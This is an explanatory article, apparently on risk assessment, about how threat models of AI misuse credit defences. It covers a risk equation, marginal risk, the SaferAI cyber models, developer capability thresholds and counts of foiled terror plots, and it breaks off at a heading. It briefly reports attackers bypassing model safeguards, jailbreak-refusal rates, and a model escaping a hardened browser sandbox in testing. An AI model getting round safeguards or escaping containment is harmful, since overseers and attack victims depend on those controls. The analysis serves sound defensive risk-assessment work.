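# Assumptions about defenders and countermeasures in AI threat models

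## What is a defender assumption in a threat model?

A threat model explicitly describes who could cause a harm, through which steps, and against which defences. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers write a threat model before judging whether a system is secure. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) briefly defines a threat model as a description of the attackers, their capabilities and their objectives, which leaves the defences implicit. Researchers and AI companies now write threat models for the misuse of AI, in which a person uses an AI system to help carry out a cyberattack, a fraud or a biological attack. They need these models because tests of an AI system measure only what the system can do. A system may find flaws in software or answer hard questions in virology, but *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*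 (Righetti, 2025) argues that such results do not show how much the overall risk of an attack has risen.

To get from the test result to the harm, the assessor has to make assumptions about what stands in the attacker's way. These defender assumptions include whether the company that makes synthetic DNA checks its customers, whether the target has installed last month's software fixes, and whether the police are already watching the group in question. A countermeasure here is any defence outside the AI model, and the credit for a countermeasure is the reduction in risk that an assessor attributes to it.

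Defender assumptions matter most when a developer sets a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which it has said that stronger protections or limits on release apply. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists capability thresholds as the most common form in developers' safety frameworks. Developers use ability as a proxy for risk because evaluators can measure it more reliably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. American aviation regulators, for example, hold that a failure preventing continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The paper recommends that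 AI companies first decide how much risk they will tolerate, then use a risk model to find the ability at which the risk would exceed that level, and mostly use the resulting capability threshold in their decisions.

That backward step requires a view of defences. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. How much a skill weakens a constraint depends on how strong the constraint was and which others remain.

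### The risk equation

Quantitative threat models mostly rest on one equation:

**expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success**

"Expected" means the average over many years, so 0.5 attacks a year means one attack every two years on average. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use these four factors in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies them to cyberattacks and expresses the result in dollars of damage a year. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) merge actors and attempts into a single attack volume. Murray and colleagues prefer to keep the two separate because AI can affect them differently. It may lead more people to try, and it may also lead each of them to try more often.

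Different defences change different parts of a threat model. Deterrence, such as the prospect of arrest, lowers the number of actors or attempts. Screening, patching and detection lower the probability of success. Response and recovery, such as restoring backups or distributing vaccines, lower the damage from a successful attack. Some defences do more than one of these things. An arrest, for example, can stop an attack that is under way and also reduce the number of attackers the following year, so an assessor who includes both effects should check that the same benefit isn't counted twice. It also matters which part a defence changes because a lower probability of success doesn't prevent successful attacks from increasing with the number of attempts. A filter that stops nine attempts in ten still lets through twice as many when the number of attempts doubles.

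The probability of success is usually the most complicated factor, and modellers break it into a chain of steps. Each point where the attacker can fail or be stopped is a barrier. Some barriers are countermeasures and others are difficulties in the task itself. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and name information as the main barrier only at the planning stage. At the others they list physical materials, DNA screening, hands-on skill, the practical difficulties of an operation and institutional controls. Laboratory work is difficult whether or not anyone is defending against an attack, but a screening programme exists only while people run it, and it can improve, deteriorate or close. Describing both barriers as "hard to do" hides which part of the protection depends on continued effort. Murray and colleagues ask experts estimating the probability of a step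 to consider which existing defences an AI system of a given ability would help to overcome, and which would hold however capable the system became.

The baseline is the level of risk without the AI capability being assessed. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed, volume or reach from using AI. Murray and colleagues use historical rates, case studies and incident reports to estimate the baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimate the four factors again for attackers who have an AI system of a stated ability.

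### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempt some kind of attack 200 times a year and that 2% of the attempts, or four a year, get through all the technical steps. A barrier, perhaps a check by suppliers, stops 90% of these, so 0.4 attacks succeed each year, or two in five years. If an AI system raises the share that gets through the technical steps from 2% to 10%, 20 attempts reach the barrier each year. If the barrier still stops 90% of them, two succeed each year.

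If society tolerates one successful attack a year, the AI capability has pushed the risk past that limit. But if the barrier actually stops 98% of capable attempts, only 0.4 of the twenty succeed, the same as the example's starting figure. If the barrier stops only 50%, two attacks a year succeed even without AI, so the risk exceeded the limit before anyone trained the system.

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the capability threshold. Write *N* for the yearly attempts, *c* for the share of capable attempts that the barrier stops, and *T* for the tolerated number of successes. The technical success rate *p* at which the risk reaches the tolerance is then

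*p* = *T* / (*N* × (1 − *c*))

| Share of capable attempts stopped | Successes a year without AI (2%) | Successes a year with AI (10%) | Technical success rate at which the tolerance is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 10 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 2 | 5% |
| 98% | 0.08 | 0.4 | 25% |

An AI system that brings attackers to 10% is therefore twice as capable as the threshold allows under one assumption about the barrier and well short of the threshold under another, even though the system is the same in every row.

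In the table, raising the credit given to the defence from 90% to 98% cuts the share of capable attempts that get past the barrier from 10% to 2%. This fivefold reduction matches the fivefold increase in technical success from AI, so an eight-point error about the defence can cancel or compound the whole effect of AI. AI also multiplies the number of successful attacks by five in every row. Even a perfect experiment comparing people working with and without AI would therefore find the same fivefold uplift in each case, and would not show whether the result was 0.4 attacks a year or ten.

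The historical record alone doesn't show whether attacks have been rare because defenders stopped them or because few people tried. If 2% of attempts are technically capable of succeeding, a baseline of 0.4 attacks a year fits both 200 attempts a year with a barrier that stops 90% of the capable ones and 20 attempts a year with no barrier. If AI raises technical success to 10%, the expected number of attacks rises to two a year in both cases. But if AI also gets attackers past the barrier, the expected number rises to 20 a year in the first case and stays at two in the second.

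The example assumes a single barrier that works equally well against attackers with and without AI. Real attack paths have several barriers, and it is harder to tell whether an assessor can simply multiply their effects.

### Marginal risk

In 2024 much of the argument about AI misuse concerned open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control. Critics pointed to what such models could do; defenders of openness replied that a search engine could do much of it too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to put the dispute on common ground by asking about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow, given existing defences. They adapted threat modelling from computer security into six steps:

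1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists already, without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, both technical and legal.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk, over and above that existing risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the new risk, with new defences or changes to old ones.
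6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Defences thus appear in both step 3, which covers them as they are, and step 5, which covers how they might change. Separating the two is useful because they can lead to opposite conclusions about risk. Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so an existing defence may already cover what looks like a new danger. But they also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm existing police resources.

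Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Three of the seven, on spear-phishing, disinformation and non-consensual intimate imagery, did not address existing defences. In their view, an incomplete study may still be right, but it is insufficient on its own to show that open models have increased the risk. The finding helps explain why the debate had been so contentious, since researchers had covered different steps, with different assumptions, and had drawn conclusions about the overall risk.

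In their two trial analyses, they judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for digitally altered intimate imagery. Attackers already had tools for finding software flaws, while defenders used several layers of protection, paid outsiders to report flaws and could run the same tools on their own systems first. They judged the defences against altered imagery to be poor because the models run on ordinary phones and laptops, and the most promising place to intervene is on the platforms that spread the images.

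The judgement on software flaws shows why the sixth step belongs in the list. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that it rested on defender assumptions that could become outdated: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. By July 2026, Rescorla was writing that AI models had become very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the situation favoured attackers and might do so for some time. Because the 2024 analysis stated its assumptions instead of reporting only that the risk was low, readers can see which ones to re-examine.

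When assessors use marginal risk to approve one release after another, small increases can add up to a large risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the slowly boiling frog, since each increase can seem acceptable beside the tools that came before. In the worked example, if the starting point is 0.4 attacks a year and each new model adds 0.2, the fourth model brings the total to 1.2. The report's remedy is to compare the total with a fixed level of tolerable risk. It adds that stronger societal defences could keep marginal risk low even as uplift grows. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps do not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against its risks, and that they cover only dangers somebody has already thought of.

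### Countermeasures and model safeguards

A model safeguard is a defence built into an AI system or its service, such as a refusal to answer, a classifier that detects misuse, or an account closure. Assessors can put it into the same equation as a countermeasure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), an example argument that a system is safe to deploy, calculates the harm from novices who try to make a dangerous pathogen. It uses the number of attempts, the damage per success, and the probability of success with and without an AI assistant. It accounts for safeguards through the effort a misuser needs to get hazardous requests answered, which the developer estimates from tests in which people play the attacker.

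There are still good reasons to list the two kinds of defence separately. A safeguard protects against misuse of one model, and only while the developer controls access to it. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights after release and that users can train protective behaviour away. Rescorla concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, so policy must address what happens downstream of the model. A patched server or a check at a DNA supplier works regardless of which model the attacker used, or whether he used one.

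The other reason is that counting safeguards when setting a capability threshold would be circular, because developers use the threshold to decide when stronger safeguards are necessary. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore asks what damage a capability could do if a developer deployed it widely without those safeguards.

The more attacks a threat model assumes outside countermeasures will stop, the less the developer's safeguards must achieve. In the earlier case, AI raises technical success from 2% to 10% and the outside barrier stops 90% of attacks. Attackers who are denied the AI's help stay at 2%, so the total falls below one success a year if safeguards block more than five attackers in eight. If the barrier stops 98%, the developer needs no safeguards to stay within the tolerance. If it stops only 50%, even perfect safeguards leave two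 successful attacks a year.

### No defences, today's defences, adapting defences

Assessors make one of three broad assumptions about countermeasures, often without saying so. They can leave defences out, which in the example gives 20 attacks a year with AI. This is useful as an upper bound, and it suits a test meant only to find out what a model can do. It fails as an estimate of risk because it predicts a baseline of four attacks a year without AI, while the example's record shows 0.4.

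Modellers can instead make the static-world assumption, which holds defences at today's level while attackers gain AI. This is attractive because today's defences can be measured, but it makes the comparison one-sided, since defenders may also use AI to detect, repair and respond. Anterola and colleagues set this defensive gain to zero in their cyber estimate, so they describe the result as gross rather than net harm.

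Threat modelers can instead assume that defenders adapt, including by using AI themselves. One of Karnofsky's criteria for a capability that merits commitments in advance is that the potential damage must remain high despite the countermeasures people might adopt after seeing what the new models can do. In his example, early incidents of fraud might lead banks to invest in better detection, using the same kind of AI as the fraudsters, and so reduce the danger before losses grow too large. Expecting defenders to adapt can therefore be enough to remove a capability from the list of dangerous ones.

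The expectation covers how quickly the defense will improve as well as how strong it will become. If the barrier in the example stays at 90% for two years before improving to 98%, four attacks succeed in those two years. An assessor who assumes 98% from the first day would predict 0.8 successful attacks over the same period.

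## Do current risk models and safety frameworks assume a static world?

Most current risk models and safety frameworks assume a static world, though few state the assumption openly. One that does is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by the research organisation SaferAI. It contains nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state agency and including data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure.

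The modellers split each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of fourteen tactics that intruders use, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step does, so the estimators give the probability of each step assuming the previous one worked, and the modellers multiply these probabilities.

### How the SaferAI models treat defences

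The models account for existing defences indirectly. The modellers treat the strength of defence as a property of the target, so a large enterprise is harder to attack than a small one. The baseline also comes from attacks on defended networks, so its success rates already reflect the antivirus software, patching and police work of the time. Much of that data covers the two to three years before the report. The modellers cite its age as evidence that the baseline contains little AI use by attackers, but it also means that the modelled defences are roughly those of 2022 to 2025.

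To estimate uplift, the modellers assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they bypass its safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model. The estimators then judge how each risk factor would change if the AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking skill. Human experts did this for only one scenario, ransomware against small enterprises. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached, nine agreed to join a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used simulated experts, created by prompting a language model to answer as five different specialists. Where both groups assessed the same scenario, the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

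With the AI of autumn 2025, estimated yearly harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large enterprises. The modellers attribute these falls to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The seven-out-of-nine count therefore depends heavily on simulated judgement, and the modellers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

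The modellers' forecast that more attacks will succeed is also conditional on "the absence of improvement to defenses". None of the nine models includes new or better defences, whether or not they use AI. The models do take some account of existing policing, because the simulated experts cited the risk of detection by law enforcement as a reason why each attacker would not launch many more attacks. But nobody estimated how policing might change. The modellers justify leaving out improvements to defences by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

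### Do attackers adopt AI faster?

The SaferAI report cites two works for this claim, one of which is a RAND paper on the offence-defence balance in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. But a finding about pathogens is weak evidence about how quickly a ransomware group and a bank's security team will adopt new software.

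The other work, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), collects nine arguments that cyberattackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each one. Several of these arguments support SaferAI's claim. Defenders need approval to buy tools, hire staff or wipe a compromised machine, while a criminal can load a new tool without asking anyone. Defenders also have to keep their systems running, and the fear of causing an outage makes them slow to install changes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines.

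Other parts of the analysis favour defenders. Attackers already move quickly when someone discloses a new flaw, so Lohn thinks further speed may help defenders more, especially in installing fixes widely. AI systems that can work reliably without supervision could also give small organisations a capable defender they could not otherwise afford. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer and describes the individual assessments as preliminary. The analysis supports the claim that many defenders will be slow, but it doesn't justify assuming that they gain nothing from AI.

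Defenders can also be slow to adopt new technology without being slow to respond to attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models the ratio between how fast defenders detect an intruder and how fast the intruder gets past their defences. A small change in this ratio affects the chance of a breach as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks, so it matters a great deal which side AI speeds up more, which the paper describes as hard to predict. Defenders can deliberately slow an attack by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the rate of data transfers or locking accounts, and attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

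Even if attackers adopt AI first, a static model stays accurate only as long as their lead lasts. In the earlier example of a barrier that improves from 90% to 98% after two years, a static model is correct for those two years. Over five years, it predicts ten successful attacks, but the correct expected number is 5.2, because successful attacks fall from two a year to 0.4 once the barrier improves.

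The SaferAI report gives no estimate of the lag. This matters most for its second set of results, which describe attackers with an AI that can solve every task in the tests. No such AI existed when the modellers ran their calculations, yet in the models, attackers who use it still face the baseline defences.

### What happens when both sides invest more?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. They argue that in some kinds of conflict the growth helps attackers at first and defenders later. Extra resources help an attacker exploit gaps while defences are sparse, but few gaps remain once the defender has covered nearly everything. For example, a wall along half of a border does little good because an invader can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more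 than twice as much.

Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero days, software flaws that attackers know about and the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*. If the two searches are independent, each flaw that the attackers find has a chance of *D*/*N* of being known to the defenders too. The expected number of zero days in the attackers' hands is then

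*S* = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

If both sides find the same number of flaws, *S* rises until each has found half of them and then falls, reaching zero when both have found them all. In a system with ten flaws the formula gives these results:

| Flaws attackers find | Flaws defenders find | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.4 |

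Suppose each side starts by finding two flaws, and AI then lets attackers find eight. A static model keeps the defenders at two and predicts 6.4 zero days. If the defenders also reach eight, the number is 1.6, the same as before either side had AI. But if AI raises both sides only to five, the number rises from 1.6 to 2.5. Defenders can therefore match every increase in the attackers' effort and still be worse off for a time.

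The result depends on several simplifying assumptions: the number of flaws is finite, no new ones appear during the period, the two sides search independently, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed some of these assumptions and found that the pattern held even with diminishing returns to effort. They also found that overlap between the two sides' discoveries helped the defender, which could matter if both use similar AI tools.

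New flaws are a more serious problem, because defenders gain the later advantage only if they find a large majority of flaws, faster than new ones appear. If a system has 40 flaws instead of ten and each side finds eight, the attackers again hold 6.4 zero days. Lohn notes that AI could increase the amount of software in use, and so the amount to defend.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag in cybersecurity, points out that the later advantage also depends on companies investing in defence. The bottom row of the table shows the position of a company that doesn't. The model also removes a flaw from the attackers' stock as soon as defenders find it. In practice, attackers can use a known flaw against any system that hasn't been patched, so patching delays limit how far better discovery can reduce attacks.

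Garfinkel and Dafoe did not claim that the pattern is universal. They found it in a model of ground invasions, thought it might hold for drone swarms, and doubted it would hold for missile defence. They called the short-term effect of automated flaw discovery ambiguous. At the time, people could still find flaws that automated tools missed, so the large increase in effort that the argument concerns was still mostly to come.

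### What developers' thresholds presume about defences

By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. This put Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack "against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

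Because the definition includes the word "hardened", the threshold depends more on the best defences than on typical ones. A model that could break into thousands of neglected servers but nothing better protected would meet neither condition, however much damage it could do.

OpenAI does not define "hardened" or tie it to the security practice of a particular year, either in this announcement or in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which it published in August when it could not yet rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. If the word refers to current practice, the threshold rises as defenders improve, and a model could drop below it without changing. If it refers to practice when OpenAI wrote the definition, evaluators may eventually test models against protections that nobody would still call strong.

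The two conditions also differ in how much defenders' responses matter. A model can meet the first by producing working exploits, regardless of how quickly anyone would detect their use, issue a fix or restore the affected systems. The second requires a complete attack, so a target's monitoring and response would affect the result if the test included them. OpenAI's published evidence for Astra mostly concerns exploits. Astra escaped the protected environment of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer, and it combined flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI describes no trial against a network with staff who could respond to the attack, and tests in cyber ranges can also leave out such responses.

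For Astra's release, OpenAI relied on model safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it added classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI considered adapting defenders in its access plans. It wrote that advanced models "should help defenders identify and address vulnerabilities before attackers do", and it planned a staged release of Astra's strongest cyber functions, first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders. In these announcements, OpenAI gives no credit for future patching when it classifies the model, although more patching is one of the purposes of the access programme. It also doesn't say whether successful patching would change the classification.

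Earlier thresholds for biological weapons mentioned defences even less. Karnofsky quotes the definitions three developers used in 2024, which they may have revised since.

| Definition | Deciding words | Defences it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber level, 2026 | "hardened" systems and targets | Strong ones, with no date given |
| Google, first level for biological threats, 2024 | "compared to other means" | The same ones with and without AI, none named |
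| Anthropic, dangerous capabilities, 2024 | "relative to today's baseline level of risk" | Those existing "today", by implication |
| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, 2024 | "meaningfully improved assistance" | None stated |

Google's definition compared a non-expert who has the AI model with one who relies on other tools. Both would face the same DNA suppliers and the same police, so the comparison would measure uplift but not how many attacks either person could complete. Anthropic's definition gave search engines and textbooks as examples of what produced the baseline risk, but that risk also depends on defences, which affect how often someone using those sources succeeds. The word "today" is also ambiguous. If it moves forward with each new model, every release is compared with the last, and risk can accumulate gradually.

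None of the four definitions contains a rule for moving the threshold when defences change. Karnofsky's proposals suggest one way to make such a change visible. His threshold for advanced chemical and biological weapons is met if AI could bring a moderately resourced state programme up to the level of a top team of experts "as of 2023". A developer could date the defences in a threshold in the same way, for instance by specifying systems hardened to the standard of 2026. Evaluators could then tell whether a later result came from a stronger model or a weaker target.

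### The case for a static assumption

The strongest reason for assuming that defences stay fixed is that AI capabilities can appear suddenly. Karnofsky accepts that the danger from an AI adviser on biological weapons depends on "contingent facts about societal preparedness and countermeasures", and that society might control that danger by restricting materials and DNA synthesis. He still thinks it prudent to prepare for capabilities that would cause major risks "in the world as it is". In August, OpenAI had little warning. It reported that evaluations over the previous few days had led it to conclude, the night before its announcement, that it could not rule out the Critical level. No supplier could introduce a screening programme in that time, and few organisations could replace old equipment.

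Static risk models are also easier to check. The SaferAI modellers chose tests with fixed scoring so that a given score would always represent the same level of capability, and they linked each level to an estimate of risk. Other researchers can enter a new AI model's score and get the corresponding estimate. If every estimate also included a forecast of security budgets and new laws, two assessors could agree completely about the AI and still reach opposite conclusions about the risk.

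A static assumption also stops developers from counting defences that have only been promised. This matters because a developer that wants to release a model has an interest in believing that banks will improve their fraud detection or that software companies will fix flaws in time.

### The case against it

A static model overstates risk if defences improve and understates it if they get worse. People often regard the static assumption as cautious because they expect defences only to improve. Let *a* be the factor by which attackers' use of AI multiplies expected harm, and *d* the factor by which changes in defences multiply it over the same period. Together they multiply expected harm by *a* × *d*, and a static model sets *d* to 1. If *a* is 3, the static estimate is three times the original harm. If better defences halve the harm, it rises to only 1.5 times its original level, and the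 static model overstates the risk by a factor of two. If defences get worse and *d* is 1.5, harm rises to 4.5 times its original level.

Defences could plausibly get worse. Karnofsky warns that an extreme spread of valuable flaws could overwhelm defenders' ability to release fixes. Lohn notes that if one AI system writes a large share of new software, it may reproduce the same weakness in many places, and that AI components add weaknesses of their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even developing AI for defence may speed up attacks. A risk estimate that assumes static defences is therefore not an upper bound, which weakens the argument that such estimates are cautious.

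Old data creates a related problem. The SaferAI modellers warn that sources more than a year old may not reflect current conditions and that ransom payments can change greatly from one year to the next. The criminal group Cl0p, for example, used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. A defence credited with stopping encryption would therefore help less against Cl0p today than in the period the data covers.

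*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* mostly reports results as a ratio between estimates with and without AI, which removes part of this error. If the baseline overstates the success of all attacks by the same proportion, the overstatement cancels out in the ratio. It remains in estimates of dollar losses, which a developer needs for comparison with a fixed tolerance for harm. The ratio also doesn't correct for defences that change after attackers adopt AI, because that change affects only the estimate with AI.

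The arguments for a static assumption mostly support using a measured, dated picture of defences, and give much less support to assuming that the picture will stay accurate for years. A modeller can keep the benefits by stating the date of the defences and the period the estimate covers, then publishing separate results for better and worse defences. The SaferAI modellers say they could easily extend their models to include defenders' reactions. The simplest extension would multiply each result by a range of values for *d* to show readers how far defences would have to improve or deteriorate to change the conclusion.

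## How often have weapons and terror plots been stopped, or failed on their own?

Assessors use counts of past terrorist plots to judge how often police intervene in time and how often attackers fail through their own mistakes. Any measured, dated figure for policing has to start from this record, because attacks meant to kill many people are rare, and those with chemical or biological weapons are rarer still. Network intrusions, by contrast, happen often enough for modellers to estimate success rates from incident reports. Police intervention and attackers' mistakes both lower the probability of success in the risk equation, but AI may affect them differently, because good technical advice can correct an attacker's mistakes without making him harder to catch.

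### Completed, failed, foiled and abandoned plots

Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson built one of the main datasets for START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) calls a plot completed if the attackers carried it through to its last stage, whether or not it had the physical effect they wanted. A successful plot achieved the planned action, such as an explosion, however many people it hurt. A failed plot went wrong because of something the plotters did, and a foiled plot went wrong because somebody intervened, whether a police officer, a relative or a passer-by. One plot can fall into several categories, as when one bomb explodes and police find the other.

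An abandoned plot is one the plotters give up before attempting it. START counts a change of mind as a failure, while some databases of chemical and biological plots record abandonment separately. Whether an assessor credits a technical barrier or a countermeasure depends on why the plotters gave up. They may have been unable to make the weapon, or they may have thought the police were watching.

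Other researchers classify plots differently. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit tried to set off a bomb, but it did not detonate. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) lists this as an executed plot because the attacker got as far as trying. Under START's definitions, it was both completed and failed. An assessor who reads "executed" as "succeeded" would underestimate how often plots fail because of the attacker's own mistakes.

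### What the main datasets count

Strom and colleagues searched public sources for plots against American targets outside war zones from 1999 to 2009. They found 86 plots intended to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Of these, 68 were foiled and 18 were carried out, so they infer that the United States stops about 80% of such plots. START's dataset covers 121 jihadist plots in the United States between 1993 and 2017. Fifteen succeeded completely, six failed completely and one had mixed results. Somebody intervened in the other 99, but nine of those still had some success.

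Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) compiles figures from member states, which classify attacks under their own laws. For 2025 it lists 22 completed, three failed and 20 foiled attacks.

| Plots counted | Total | Foiled | Share foiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues: US targets, 1999–2009 | 86 | 68 | 79% |
| START: jihadist, United States, 1993–2017 | 121 | 99 (wholly or partly) | 82% |
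| Europol: all types, EU, 2024 | 58 | 19 | 33% |
| Europol: all types, EU, 2025 | 45 | 20 | 44% |
| Europol: jihadist, EU, 2023–2025 | 62 | 42 | 68% |
| Europol: left-wing and anarchist, EU, 2023–2025 | 65 | 1 | 2% |

Much of the spread comes from what each dataset includes. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, and police had foiled none of them. Including them would lower the American figure from 79% to about 31%. The left-wing and anarchist attacks in Europe also mostly targeted buildings and vehicles, and in 2025 they injured nobody. Strom and colleagues note that investigators usually give small attacks on property a lower priority.

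An interdiction rate describes how often a particular police force stops a particular kind of attacker. In 2025, Austria reported seven attacks, six of them foiled, while Germany reported four, all completed. These numbers are too small to rank the two countries' police, but they are a reason not to apply one country's rate everywhere. The rates for jihadist plots are probably the closer comparison for a plot to cause mass casualties, because police give both a high priority.

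### How plots come to light

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) found that most disruptions happened because police or intelligence officers obtained precise information about a specific plot, usually through ground-level domestic work. Popular accounts of counterterrorism often instead feature an analyst who connects scattered clues.

The counts by Strom and colleagues fit this account. Federal law enforcement provided the first clue in 20 of the 68 foiled plots, the public in 20, state or local police in 15 and intelligence agencies in 13. In 12 cases a plotter had asked an undercover agent or informant to take part, and in another 12 a member of the public reported a specific plot. Police discovered nearly one in five of the plots while investigating apparently ordinary crimes. The intelligence figure is probably too low, because agencies don't publicise all their successes.

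Surveillance was more prominent in START's results, where it was the main means of disruption in 36% of foiled plots. Informants accounted for 29%, and tips from the community or family for 17%. Of 114 plots with enough information, 61 came to light early, while the plotters were still telling others what they intended, but 30 came to light only during the attack itself.

In the same dataset, nobody intervened in 22 of the 121 plots, and six of those 22 (27%) failed completely. This is a better guide to how often attackers fail when left alone than the share of all plots that involved a failure (16 of 121), because police stopped most of the others before anyone could learn whether they would have worked. But 22 plots is a small sample, and the plotters whom police missed may have been more careful than the rest or have chosen easier attacks.

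### Why the rate can't simply be read off

Attacks are hard to hide, but plots are recorded only if someone discovers and publicises them. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably miss plots stopped by secret intelligence work and plots that ended on their own. These gaps make the police look less effective than they are and understate how often plots fail on their own. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, several widely used public terrorism databases leave out foiled attacks altogether.

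Sting operations can inflate estimates of how often plots are stopped. In START's data, 12 of the plots that investigators knew about from the start reached the final step before anyone stopped them. In most of these, undercover officers supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspect to use or collect them. Some suspects might never have found a working weapon by themselves. START notes criticism that such operations risk entrapment, and Dahl reports that organisations studying federal prosecutions consider the government's claims of foiled plots exaggerated.

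If half of the 68 foiled plots in *Building on Clues* would have collapsed on their own, then the police stopped 34 of 52 viable plots, or 65% instead of 79%. The share that got through, which is the number used in the risk equation, would rise from 21% to 35%.

Police work also deters some people from ever starting a plot, but they leave no record, so the nearest evidence is indirect. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, observes that surges and declines in abandoned and foiled plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons appear to follow stronger enforcement. But a fall in recorded plots could mean either that fewer people tried or that police detected fewer of them. A claim that deterrence reduced attempts therefore needs evidence other than the number of foiled plots.

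### The record for chemical and biological weapons

Only seven of the 86 plots that Strom and colleagues studied involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so specialised databases have to cover many countries and decades. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced one with 517 events from 1990 to 2017, including plots that never reached an attack. Binder's updated version has 593 events up to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of those 284 used a biological agent. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack or attempt has involved a toxin, which is a poison made by an organism and cannot spread from person to person.

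About half of the recorded events never became attacks, but the police can't be credited with all of that. Attacks or attempts made up 49 of 125 events in the United States and 42 of 52 in Iraq. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency, when there may be little ordinary policing. The American justice system also publishes more about suspects than most do, which may add minor plots to the U.S. total.

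Binder identifies 32 chemical or biological plots that the people involved are known to have abandoned. At least 12 of them led to a later plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State dropped a chemical plan, tried to place a bomb on an aircraft, failed, and returned to a chemical plan before police intervened. In a model that counts only biological harm, the first abandonment would count as complete protection, but in a model of total harm it should count only for the difference in harm between the two kinds of attack.

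Binder also finds that people who pursue these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. But a separate database of individual perpetrators includes 12 who each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths, and only one of the 12 is known to have had an advanced education. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives. These cases show that a lack of schooling does little to prevent some kinds of poisoning, but not that such people could make a biological weapon capable of killing thousands.

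### Aum Shinrikyo

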